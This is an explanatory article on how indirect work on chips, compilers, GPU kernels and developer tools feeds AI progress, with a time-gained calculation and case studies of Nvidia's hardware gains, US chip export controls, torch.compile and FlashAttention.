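# Indirect contributions to AI progress through hardware, compilers and developer tools, and how to weigh them

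## What an indirect contribution to AI progress is

AI developers depend on much technology that other people built, often for other purposes. Their models run on chips descended from video-game graphics hardware, under operating systems that also serve banks and websites. Their code passes through compilers and version-control systems that other programmers use too. An engineer who improves one of these technologies may help AI developers without training any models. Engineers who think advanced AI could be dangerous therefore have a practical reason to ask how large that effect is.

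In May 2022, a user of LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk is a constant topic, started a thread titled *Will working here advance AGI?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) The user often talked to developers who did not want to hasten AGI by accident, but neither the user nor the developers could decide whether particular companies were hastening it.

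One commenter took a very broad view of indirect contributions. Apart from work at two or three safety organisations, the commenter advised avoiding AI work and "anything AI needs": hardware, operating systems, compilers, version-control tools (which record every change to code), issue trackers (which list open bugs and tasks) and development methodologies. The advice exempted people who would have to make a significant personal sacrifice to follow it.

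A commenter with the username lc ranked jobs instead. The worst were on capabilities teams, which make models more able rather than safer, at companies aiming for AGI, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Pioneering machine-learning research at a general technology company came next, followed by work on machine-learning tooling, which includes software frameworks such as PyTorch, chips designed for machine learning, and companies like Scale, which supplies training data. The commenter placed making money for the parent companies "somewhere deep below that", and some general computer engineering at about the same level.

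The original poster also asked about NextSilicon, because friends were thinking of working there. The person who replied knew only that the firm made supercomputer chips not optimised for neural networks. They guessed that 40 people joining it would be less risky than one person going into AI capabilities research, and added that it would be safer still if nobody did either.

These are guesses by forum users, who agree on the rough order but differ on where to stop counting indirect contributions. The first commenter gave version control and chips the same status, lc's ranking doesn't show how far apart its items are, and nobody in the thread derived the figure of 40. Another participant thought it would help to know "the underlying model of AGI production", which is roughly what the thread lacked.

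### From a researcher's code to the chip factory

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and rules for combining them with an input. To train a language model, a program takes a batch of text, passes it in numerical form through many layers of weights, and predicts each next word (the forward pass). It compares the predictions with the real text, then works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass). It adjusts every weight slightly and takes the next batch. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Running the finished model, called inference, needs only the forward pass. The weights stay fixed, and the model produces its answer a word or a fragment of a word at a time. Both training and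 inference consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. The amount of calculation they require is called compute and is counted in arithmetic operations.

Several layers of other people's work lie between the researcher and that arithmetic. The research code is at the top, and is usually a fairly short Python description of the model and its training procedure. It calls a framework, such as PyTorch, which supplies the standard operations and works out the backward pass automatically.

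The framework uses a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a chip can execute. According to PyTorch's *torch.compiler* documentation (2023), one component records the operations in the researcher's program as a graph, another captures the backward pass in advance so that the compiler can speed up both the forward and backward passes, and a third turns the graph into fast code. The compiler can gain speed, for instance, by fusing neighbouring operations into one, which reduces memory reads and writes. The next step depends on the processor, as *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes. For graphics processors (GPUs), PyTorch generates code in Triton, a language from OpenAI, and Triton's own compiler turns it into kernels, small programs that each run one operation on the GPU. For ordinary processors, PyTorch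 generates C++ and passes it to GCC or Clang, compilers that programmers use for all kinds of C++ software.

The operating system is next, and it starts programs, allocates memory and moves data between disks, network and chips. The chip is below the operating system, and the factory that prints the chip's circuits is below the chip. The factory limits both how fast chips can be and how many exist.

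Faults in the underlying tools can reach AI models just as improvements do. Li and colleagues cite OLMo, a large language model whose training failed to converge because of a bug in PyTorch's compiler. Such bugs produce wrong numbers without a crash or warning, so a compiler engineer's mistake can spoil a model the engineer has never heard of.

Version control, issue trackers and development methods, the last items in the "anything AI needs" list, don't belong in this column because they don't handle any of the computation. Any effect they have on AI comes through the time of the people who write the code.

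### The inputs, and which layer feeds which

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names compute, algorithmic advances and data as the three drivers of progress at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that train them. These drivers depend on two further inputs, money and researchers' time. Money pays for the chips and staff, and algorithmic advances come from researchers' time and a lot of compute for experiments.

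Algorithmic advances are usually measured by software efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of model performance. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. Efficiency is hard to measure, though, because changing some of the statistical assumptions can shift an estimate by nearly another factor of ten. Much of the gain may also come from better data, in which case two of the three drivers, algorithms and data, overlap.

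Multiplying compute by software efficiency gives effective compute, a common measure of the combined inputs to a model. It helps to break the compute part down further:

effective compute = money spent on chips × price-performance × utilisation × software efficiency

Price-performance is how much calculation a dollar of hardware buys. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real program achieves. It is often far below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data or for each other. Each layer mainly affects one of these terms.

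| Layer or tool | What an improvement mainly raises |
|---|---|
| Research code | Software efficiency |
| Framework | Researchers' time, utilisation |
| Compiler and GPU kernels | Utilisation |
| Operating system | Utilisation |
| Chip and chip factory | Price-performance |
| Version control, issue trackers, methods | Researchers' time, and through it software efficiency |

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, training costs grow about 3.5 times a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in costs by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, so spending and price-performance together account for about all of the growth in compute, with no obvious contribution from utilisation. This is only a rough check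 because the periods do not match exactly.

Compiler and operating-system work does add to AI progress, but it tends not to show up in the totals. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post on large language models (LLMs), explains why with an example. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then rework the low-level code until utilisation is back at 60%. From outside, the company seems only to have added compute at the same utilisation, but without the engineers' work it would have a third less useful calculation. The post's writer says they have no experience training LLMs, but the example relies only on arithmetic.

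### What "indirect" covers

A direct contribution is work on AI models themselves: their architecture, training methods, training data or training runs. An indirect contribution is work on something AI developers use, even if it wasn't made for them. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the nanoGPT speedrun, an effort to train a small language model in as little time as possible, became 9% faster in 2024 when its participants moved to a newer version of PyTorch. The participants' work on their model was direct, and the work of the PyTorch engineers who made the new version faster was indirect. The distinction isn't always clear, because the same code can fall in either category. Writing GPU kernels for one particular training run is a direct contribution, but releasing them in a public library is an indirect one.

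In ordinary talk, "indirect" doesn't distinguish between the number of steps from the work to the model, the breadth of the tool's other uses, and the intention of its makers. A contribution can be indirect in one of these ways but not the others. lc's ranking relies on intention, since it places hardware "designed explicitly for ML" well above general computer engineering. The advice to avoid anything AI needs uses none of these three criteria, only whether AI developers depend on the thing.

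PyTorch uses Triton's compiler for graphics processors and a general C++ compiler, such as GCC, for ordinary ones. Both compilers occupy the same position in PyTorch's path, so the number of steps is the same. Triton exists largely for neural networks, whereas GCC's developers serve anyone who writes C++. If Triton matters more to AI, the main reason is that frontier training does its heavy arithmetic on graphics processors and similar chips, so far more of AI's calculation passes through code like Triton's.

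Breadth is also a poor guide because software can be copied at no cost, so a tool's other uses don't reduce its benefit to AI. If a new version of GCC made every program 1% faster, AI programs would get the full 1%, however many browsers and games got it too. But a chip can only be in one place at a time, so while factories are short of capacity, physics laboratories and AI data centres compete for chips.

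NextSilicon's later history shows that intention can be an unreliable test. Sandia Lab News' *Not the largest supercomputer, but maybe the most interesting* (2026) describes Spectra, a prototype with 128 of the firm's Maverick-2 chips, which Sandia National Laboratories and its partners are testing for physics simulations that help assess the US nuclear arsenal. On that evidence, the forum's description of the company was right. But in the press release *Maverick-2 Powers HPC & AI At Half The Power*, NextSilicon offers the same chip for AI as well as for scientific research and high-performance computing (HPC), and says it runs unmodified programs in CUDA, the Nvidia programming system behind much AI software. In the talk *Breaking the CPU and GPU Boundaries in Simulation & Modelling*, the firm's co-founder Tayari (2026) reported success at decoding, the word-by-word stage of running a language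 model, and argued that general-purpose hardware is the better preparation for AGI because AI algorithms keep changing.

These are a vendor's statements, and the slide on decoding contains no figures, so they are weak evidence that the chip matters to AI. But they do undermine the assumption behind the 40-to-1 guess, that the product was not for neural networks. A chip that multiplies numbers quickly for one purpose can often do so for another, and its designers do not control how buyers use it.

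### Total and marginal contribution

AI companies train their models on Linux, but that doesn't mean every improvement to Linux contributes much to AI progress. A tool's total contribution is what would be lost if the tool didn't exist. For Linux this is clearly large, even allowing for the other systems people would have used instead. The marginal contribution is what one more improvement adds. An engineer interviewed in *Build to Last* (2025) points out that the Linux kernel, the system's core, has existed for decades "with tons of different people working on it". A new contributor is therefore changing a system that already works well for training frontier models, and most changes, such as a driver for a new webcam, do nothing for AI.

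Total contributions also cannot serve as shares of the credit. Frontier models would not exist without any one of chips, compilers, operating systems and electricity. If each received credit for everything that depends on it, the credits would add up to several times the whole. The advice to avoid working on anything AI needs is based on total contributions, but someone choosing a job needs to know the marginal contribution, which is how much difference their own work would make.

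Pass-through is the fraction of a marginal improvement in a tool that ends up as faster AI progress. It can be close to zero, as when a compiler speeds up a step that was not a bottleneck. The counterfactual effect of a contribution is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. This depends partly on whether the employer would have hired somebody else.

The natural unit for that difference is time: how much sooner a given level of AI arrives. Suppose, as a simplification, that the level depends only on effective compute, and that effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year. A lasting improvement that raises it by a fraction *x* then brings the date forward by

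time gained, in years = ln(1 + *x*) / ln(*g*)

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about 5 times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gain in software efficiency at 2 to 6 times a year. Multiplying these gives a *g* of 10 to 30. A 1% improvement that reached every frontier developer in full would therefore bring any given level of AI forward by 1.1 to 1.6 days. The effect would be smaller if there were bottlenecks elsewhere, and larger if faster experiments led to better algorithms.

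## Chips: where the gains came from

A layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and needs a million multiplications and about as many additions. Developers run many input lists through the layer at once, so the computer multiplies two matrices, or grids of numbers, one containing the inputs and the other the weights.

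Parallel hardware multiplies matrices well because no entry in the result depends on any other entry. The chip can also reuse each number it fetches from memory. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but only two million input numbers, each used 1,000 times. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a modest number of cores, each built to run one sequence of instructions quickly. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different numbers. It cuts the matrices into tiles, spreads the tiles over its units and adds up the partial results.

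### Hardware that gamers paid for

Nvidia first designed GPUs for video games, which calculate the colour of millions of pixels many times a second by running the same short program for each one. Sales of its GeForce gaming cards paid for faster designs, and from 2007 CUDA let programmers use the cards for other calculations. According to Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, Huang said in a 2025 speech, "GeForce brought CUDA to the world. CUDA enabled AI."

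The turning point was AlexNet, an image-recognition network that three researchers at the University of Toronto trained in 2012 on two GeForce cards. Training took five to six days. In that year's ImageNet contest, the team's entry left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in a 2026 lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that the algorithms behind AlexNet existed in the 1980s and large image collections by the late 2000s, so only computing power was missing. As an Nvidia executive, Dally has an obvious interest in emphasizing hardware. By his own dates, the image collections were only a few years old in 2012, so the data and the hardware arrived at almost the same time. Still, the algorithms had existed for decades before there was enough computing power to make them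 practical, and the chips that provided it were developed to make games look better.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

The next generation of Nvidia chips, Kepler, also came out in 2012, and Dally says it was built for graphics and scientific computing, not for deep learning. It is the baseline for a breakdown that Dally presented in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). A single Kepler chip could do 3.94 trillion operations a second when running a neural network. The H100, from the Hopper generation, could do 4,000 trillion of the cheapest kind. Dally attributed the gain to four factors:

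16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

In his 2026 lecture, Dally extended the comparison to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and put the gain at 5,000 times over 12 years. He did not give a new figure for complex instructions, but the other factors imply about 13.

| Source of the gain | Kepler to Hopper | Kepler to Blackwell |
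|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two pieces of silicon sold as one GPU | none | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

Smaller number formats gave the largest gain. Kepler did its neural-network arithmetic on 32-bit numbers because graphics needed that precision. A multiplier circuit works like long multiplication, combining every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 therefore cuts it to about a sixteenth. Dally's energy table shows a similar ratio, with 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to multiply two 32-bit integers and 0.2 to multiply two 8-bit integers. Energy use limits speed because a chip can only get rid of so much heat.

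Neural networks tolerate short numbers because they add up many terms, so small rounding errors partly cancel. Four-bit numbers are harder to use because they can take only 16 values. To make them work, Nvidia's researchers gave each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, and cut off rare extreme values so that the 16 levels cover the common ones more finely. Dally said that going from eight bits to four gave almost another 4×, but the total of 32 implies only 2×.

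The next source of gains was complex instructions. Before a GPU can multiply anything, it has to fetch the instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules however much arithmetic follows. On older GPUs an instruction did one multiplication and one addition, which took 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead used 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Nvidia first added an instruction for four multiplications and four additions. In 2017 it added one that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the result to a third, a total of 128 operations. Nvidia calls the circuits that run these matrix instructions tensor cores.

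| Instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% | 15.8 pJ |
| Four-term dot product | 8 | 6 pJ | 500% | 4.5 pJ |
| 4-by-4 matrix multiply | 128 | 110 pJ | 27% | 1.1 pJ |

Dally's slide gives the overhead of the matrix instruction as 22%, and that of a later 8-bit version as 16%. These two figures appear to measure overhead as a share of total energy, whereas the 2,000% is relative to the arithmetic alone. Measured the same way as the 2,000%, they would be 27% and 19%, which is still a very large fall. The table's last column shows a 14-fold drop in energy per operation, close to Dally's 12.5.

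The manufacturing process contributed surprisingly little. Dally estimates that Nvidia gained 2.5× by moving from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one. Process names no longer describe real dimensions. Dally said in the 2026 lecture that the labels 28 and 4 suggest a gain of about sevenfold, while the spacing of the wires improved by a little less than threefold. But the 2.5× estimate counts only performance per watt, so it understates what manufacturing contributed. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors, compared with about 7 billion on the Kepler chip, and without that increase Nvidia's designers would not have had room for their tensor cores.

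Sparsity is the weakest factor. From 2020, Nvidia's chips could skip half of the multiplications if two of every four weights were zero. This doubles the advertised speed, but SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, says "no one uses" the feature. Without sparsity, the thousandfold gain is about 500-fold. Power use also rose, from 235 watts to 700, and none of the four factors accounts for that, so they are better read as round numbers.

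Number formats and complex instructions account for between seven and eight of the ten doublings in Dally's thousandfold gain. Epoch AI, using data on many manufacturers' chips, credits AI-oriented formats and tensor cores with about half of the improvement since their introduction. Both figures support the high rank that lc, writing on LessWrong, gives machine-learning hardware. The early gains came from gaming, but after about 2015 Nvidia's designers made the largest changes deliberately for neural networks. Dally's research group alone had more than 300 people, according to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog.

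### Which ideas the chips favour

Tensor cores speed up matrix multiplication and very little else. By the figures above, an algorithm that has to rely on ordinary multiply-add instructions uses about 14 times as much energy per operation, so a researcher with a promising algorithm of this kind starts at a large disadvantage.

In the 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even if a rival is better in principle. Neural networks fared poorly for decades, while researchers had only CPUs, and succeeded when GPUs became available. One of Hooker's more recent examples of a disadvantaged idea is capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, whose operations don't translate easily into large matrix multiplications.

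This argument is hard to test because nobody knows how good the losing ideas would have become with chips of their own. Capsule networks may simply be worse. Chip designers also try to leave some room for new ideas, and Dally defends programmable GPUs over fixed-function chips because new algorithms keep appearing. But if Hooker is even partly right, chip engineers affect the direction of AI research as well as its speed. Effective compute doesn't capture their effect on direction because it measures only quantity.

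### What a dollar buys

A faster chip helps AI developers less if it also costs more. Nvidia reports that its Blackwell-based GB200 system trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, up to 3.2 times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs. But IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that advanced Hopper chips reach about 70% of Blackwell's price-performance in training, so a dollar spent on Blackwell buys only about 1.4 times as much training as a dollar spent on those Hopper chips.

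Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It calculates price-performance by adding up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter and dividing the total by what buyers paid. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then price-performance roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, has about 200 times the performance of its P100, from 2016, at 5.5 times the price. That is about 37 times as much performance per dollar, which also works out at 49% growth a year.

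Dally's thousandfold gain over ten years amounts to a doubling every year. The two rates differ partly because they are defined differently. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. This excludes much of the gain from shorter number formats, the largest item in Dally's list. Epoch AI's earlier study of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 mostly used 32-bit speeds and found that price-performance doubled about every two and a half years. Epoch AI concluded that "Huang's law", a claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, strongly overstated the trend.

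Profit explains another part of the gap. Epoch AI scores chips relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. The GB300 scores 2.33 and Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88, partly because Google pays little more than the manufacturing cost for its own chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's high margin. A chip company can therefore keep some of the gains from its engineers' work as profit, and AI developers get the rest.

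The chip industry as a whole improves price-performance by 49% in a year. With effective compute growing 10 to 30 times a year, that improvement brings any given level of AI forward by six to nine weeks if spending is held constant.

### Memory and links between chips

These figures all assume full utilisation, which real programs fall short of in large part because of memory. In Dally's energy table, reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, and multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7. Training avoids many reads by using each number many times. But when a trained model generates an answer, the chip has to read every active weight from memory for each new token (a word or part of a word).

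*Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the investment firm Wing, reports that a chip serving few users at once performs one or two operations for each byte it loads while writing an answer, though it could perform 200 to 300. More than 99% of its arithmetic capacity can therefore go unused. The H200 has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it runs a Llama model with 70 billion weights up to 1.9 times as fast. Yet Wing reports that from the A100 of 2020 to Rubin, Blackwell's successor, low-precision arithmetic speed rose at least 56-fold and memory speed only 11-fold.

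Large models don't fit on one chip, so the connections between chips matter too. Dally estimates that the compute needed to train a leading model rose about 10 million times between AlexNet and 2024. A 5,000-fold gain per GPU leaves a factor of 2,000, which developers covered by running thousands of GPUs together, constantly exchanging results. According to Tirumala and Wong (2024), who presented Blackwell for Nvidia, the company's links carried 600 gigabytes a second per GPU in the A100's generation, 900 in Hopper's, and 1,800 in Blackwell's. Link speed therefore tripled, while 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold in Epoch AI's data.

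Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026), from Epoch AI, therefore rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) then applies the index to chip sales. Agentic inference means running models that work through long, multi-step tasks. The world's capacity for it grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6 times. Peak arithmetic thus understated the hardware's progress for this increasingly common use by almost half. An engineer who works on memory or networking may therefore do more for AI than a chip's specification sheet suggests.

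### AI that helps to design chips

Designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, by Dally's estimate, so companies have a strong incentive to automate parts of the work. If AI improved chips and those chips improved AI, the effect of each improvement would grow over time. The evidence so far concerns small parts of the design process, and some of it is disputed.

In 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published a method in *Nature* for placing the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories. Their program learned by trial and error from a score given to each finished layout. They reported that in under six hours its layouts matched or beat those of human engineers on power use, speed and area, and Google used it for several generations of its TPU chips. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method and found that human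 engineers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, often did as well or better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had skipped the program's pre-training and given it far too little compute.

The reply is partly convincing, because practice on earlier chips was central to the original method. But outsiders can't check the results on Google's own chips, because the designs are secret. Even the gains Google reports are modest. It says its layouts shortened the wiring in recent TPUs by about 3% to 6%, which improves speed and power use by a smaller percentage.

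Work on smaller circuits has caused less controversy. Nvidia reported in 2022 that a similar learning program had designed an adder, a circuit that adds two numbers, that was 25% smaller than one from a leading commercial tool and equally fast. Hopper chips contain nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed this way. In 2025 Google DeepMind said its AlphaEvolve system had removed unnecessary bits from a TPU's matrix-multiplication circuit. Neither company has published how much faster the whole chip became, and making a tiny component 25% smaller may make little difference to the chip.

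### What losing chips costs

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which makes Chinese developers a partial test of what happens when hardware is scarce. The restrictions make compute more expensive. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the rules, gave about a seventh of the GB300's performance per dollar in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. Huawei makes its own AI chips, but its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

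Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for much of that trade. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, expects that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. A competitor, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

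These are forecasts from unnamed people, and chips are not the only cause of delay. American companies have also become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Business Times reports that this had already slowed Z.AI. The time between releases also doesn't measure progress, since a company can release models half as often and make each one a bigger advance.

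Moonshot's record is also ambiguous evidence that a developer can make up for missing chips with better methods. Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that the company's Kimi K3 model came close to the leading American systems in July 2026 with comparatively limited computing resources. But according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using restricted GB300 chips in Thailand, probably for training, and of distilling an Anthropic model. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. If the accusation is true, K3 provides little evidence of how well a company can do without advanced chips. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data that suggest $3 billion of chips reached China illegally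 through Malaysia.

Even an accurate forecast from Moonshot would describe something close to the total contribution of advanced chips to one company. It could not show what a 1% faster chip adds, especially as nobody has published how much of its compute Moonshot stands to lose. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace the Chinese demand, so other companies will probably run AI on many of the chips that Moonshot can no longer rent.

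## Compilers and GPU kernels

A chip can run the same model quickly or slowly, depending on the instructions it receives. Compiler engineers and the programmers who write GPU kernels improve those instructions. Much of their work reduces the time a chip spends waiting for memory, which raises utilisation.

### From a line of Python to GPU instructions

The line `y = relu(2 * x + 1)`, where `x` is a long list of numbers, doubles each number, adds one, and replaces any negative result with zero. By default, PyTorch runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it. Researchers like this "eager" mode because it is easy to debug, but PyTorch handles only one operation at a time and so can't combine them. *PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how the torch.compile feature overcomes this limit in several steps.

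The first is graph capture. Python translates source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for its interpreter. A component called TorchDynamo intercepts the bytecode just before it runs and records the PyTorch operations as a graph, here multiply, add and relu. It also generates guards, which are quick checks that the graph's assumptions still hold the next time the code runs. If the program does something the graph can't represent, such as calling an outside library, TorchDynamo ends the graph, lets Python run that part as usual and starts a new graph afterwards. An older tool, TorchScript, could only translate whole programs. It worked on 45% of the 80 models in a collection called TorchBench, compared with 93% for TorchDynamo.

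A second component, TorchInductor, then breaks complicated operations into simpler ones. For example, it turns a base-2 logarithm into a natural logarithm multiplied by 1.4427. The resulting loops are built from a set of only 54 basic operations.

In the next step, fusion, TorchInductor lists the pairs of loops it could merge, ranks them partly by how much memory traffic each merger would save, and works down the list until no legal merger remains. In the example, this turns three loops into one.

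TorchInductor then generates a short Triton program that handles one tile, a block of perhaps a thousand numbers. The program loads the tile's numbers, does all three operations and stores the results. Triton's compiler decides which threads handle which numbers and translates the program into low-level code, which the chip maker's software turns into machine instructions. The GPU then runs many copies of the program in parallel, each on a different tile.

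All this takes time before the model can run. UW PLSE's *How does torch.compile work?* (2025) explains that the delay is worthwhile in machine learning because training and inference repeat the same forward pass many times.

### Fusion and the roofline

Without fusion, each of the three operations has its own GPU kernel, which reads the whole list from main memory and writes a new list back. That makes six passes through memory. The fused version makes two, one to read the list and one to write the result.

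Suppose the list has a billion 16-bit numbers, or two gigabytes. Nvidia's A100 moves at most about two terabytes a second, so each pass takes at least a millisecond. The separate operations need six milliseconds and the fused one needs two. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, takes well under half a millisecond, and can happen while the chip moves data, so the fused program runs about three times as fast.

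The roofline model generalises this example:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory speed × operations per byte)

On a graph, the limit rises with the number of operations per byte and then goes flat, like a roof. Each unfused operation does one calculation for every four bytes it moves, and the fused version does three. The A100's tensor cores can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a program needs about 156 operations per byte to use them fully. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about 333 operations per byte, counting both multiplications and additions, so arithmetic limits its speed. Most other operations in a neural network are memory-bound, meaning that memory traffic limits their speed, so making their arithmetic faster gains almost nothing.

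### What torch.compile adds

Ansel and colleagues tested torch.compile on more than 180 models from TorchBench, Hugging Face (mostly language models) and TIMM (vision models). On an A100, the average speed-up over eager PyTorch was 2.27× for inference and 1.41× for training. The 16-bit results, which are closer to normal practice than the 32-bit ones, varied across the three collections.

| Models | Inference | Training |
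|---|---|---|
| TorchBench (mixed) | 2.59× | 1.50× |
| Hugging Face (mostly language) | 1.91× | 1.45× |
| TIMM (vision) | 2.77× | 1.50× |

Ansel and colleagues also switched off parts of the compiler to find out where the speed came from. Without fusion and a related step called inlining, the Hugging Face models trained at 0.59 times the speed of eager PyTorch, because the compiler had broken large, well-tuned operations into small ones and could not recombine them.

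These averages probably overstate the benefit to frontier developers. The baseline was eager PyTorch on a single GPU, and the training tests left out the optimizer, the step that adjusts the weights. Large developers already fuse their most important operations by hand, and their chips also sit idle while waiting for each other. The nanoGPT speedrun, which hobbyists had already tuned heavily, gained only 9% from a newer version of PyTorch. A more typical user may gain more. In a small test shown at the Open Source Summit, torch.compile raised the throughput of MobileNet v2, a compact image-recognition model, by 48%.

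### FlashAttention

Some of the largest gains have come from fusions that a compiler couldn't find by itself, of which FlashAttention is the best known. Language models use attention to determine which earlier parts of a text matter for each token. Attention scores each token against the others, turns the scores into weights that add up to one (a step called softmax), and uses the weights to take an average. A text of *N* tokens needs a grid of *N* × *N* scores, so a thousand tokens need a million scores and a hundred thousand need ten billion.

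The standard program wrote the grid of attention scores to the GPU's main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote the resulting weights out and read those back too. Many researchers had tried to speed attention up by approximating it. Their methods did less arithmetic but often took just as long, because the bottleneck was moving data to and from memory. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) kept the calculation exact and fused it into one GPU kernel, which works on tiles small enough to fit in fast on-chip memory.

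Softmax makes this difficult because the weight for a score *s* is e^*s* divided by the sum of e^*s* over the whole row, and the whole row may not fit on the chip. The program can instead keep a running sum and correct it as it reads more scores. Programs normally subtract the largest score from every score first, so that the exponentials don't become too large for the number format. Suppose a row contains the scores 1, 3 and 5, and the chip can hold only two at a time. After the first two, the maximum is 3 and the running sum is e^(1−3) + e^(3−3) = 1.135. The third score raises the maximum to 5, so the program multiplies the old sum by e^(3−5) and adds e^(5−5), which gives 1.154, the same sum it would have got from all three scores at once. It corrects the partial average in the same way.

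For the backward pass, FlashAttention recalculates the scores from the inputs instead of storing the grid. This requires more arithmetic but less memory traffic. Dao and colleagues measured the forward and backward passes of attention on an A100, using the settings of a medium-sized GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
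| Main-memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but ran 5.7 times as fast. The roofline model accounts for much of the speedup. Standard attention moved 40.3 gigabytes, which takes 20 to 27 milliseconds at the A100's memory speed, or about half to two-thirds of its running time.

In theory, standard attention makes on the order of *N*² memory accesses for a sequence of *N* tokens. FlashAttention makes on the order of *N*²*d*²/*M*, where *d* is how many numbers represent each token within one part of the attention layer and *M* is how many numbers fit in the chip's fast memory. With a *d* of 64 and room for about 50,000 numbers, that is about a twelfth as many accesses, which is similar to the measured ninefold reduction. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this scaling for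 every size of fast memory.

A faster attention operation doesn't speed up a whole model by the same factor. On GPT-2, attention ran up to 7.6 times as fast, while complete training runs were about three times as fast as with two popular implementations. For BERT-large, a text-analysis model with a shorter input, training was only 15% faster than the record in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The competitors for that record had already tuned their code, so 15% is probably the better guide to what a skilled developer gained at that input length.

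FlashAttention also made longer texts practical, because its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length. In one test, it let a transformer process sequences of 16,000 tokens and beat chance on a task where every earlier transformer had failed. An indirect contribution can therefore expand what developers can train, as well as make training cheaper.

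FlashAttention's developers have had to rewrite it for new chips. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that FlashAttention-2 divided the work better among the GPU's processors, and that the 8-bit speed-ups of FlashAttention-3 don't work on the A100 or older chips. FlashAttention-4, from March 2026, targets Blackwell and reaches up to 71% of the peak speed of a B200 chip. On Blackwell, matrix multiplications are so fast that the softmax and its corrections have become a bottleneck. According to *AVO* (2026), FlashAttention-4 therefore assigns the softmax and the corrections to separate groups of threads, which run at the same time.

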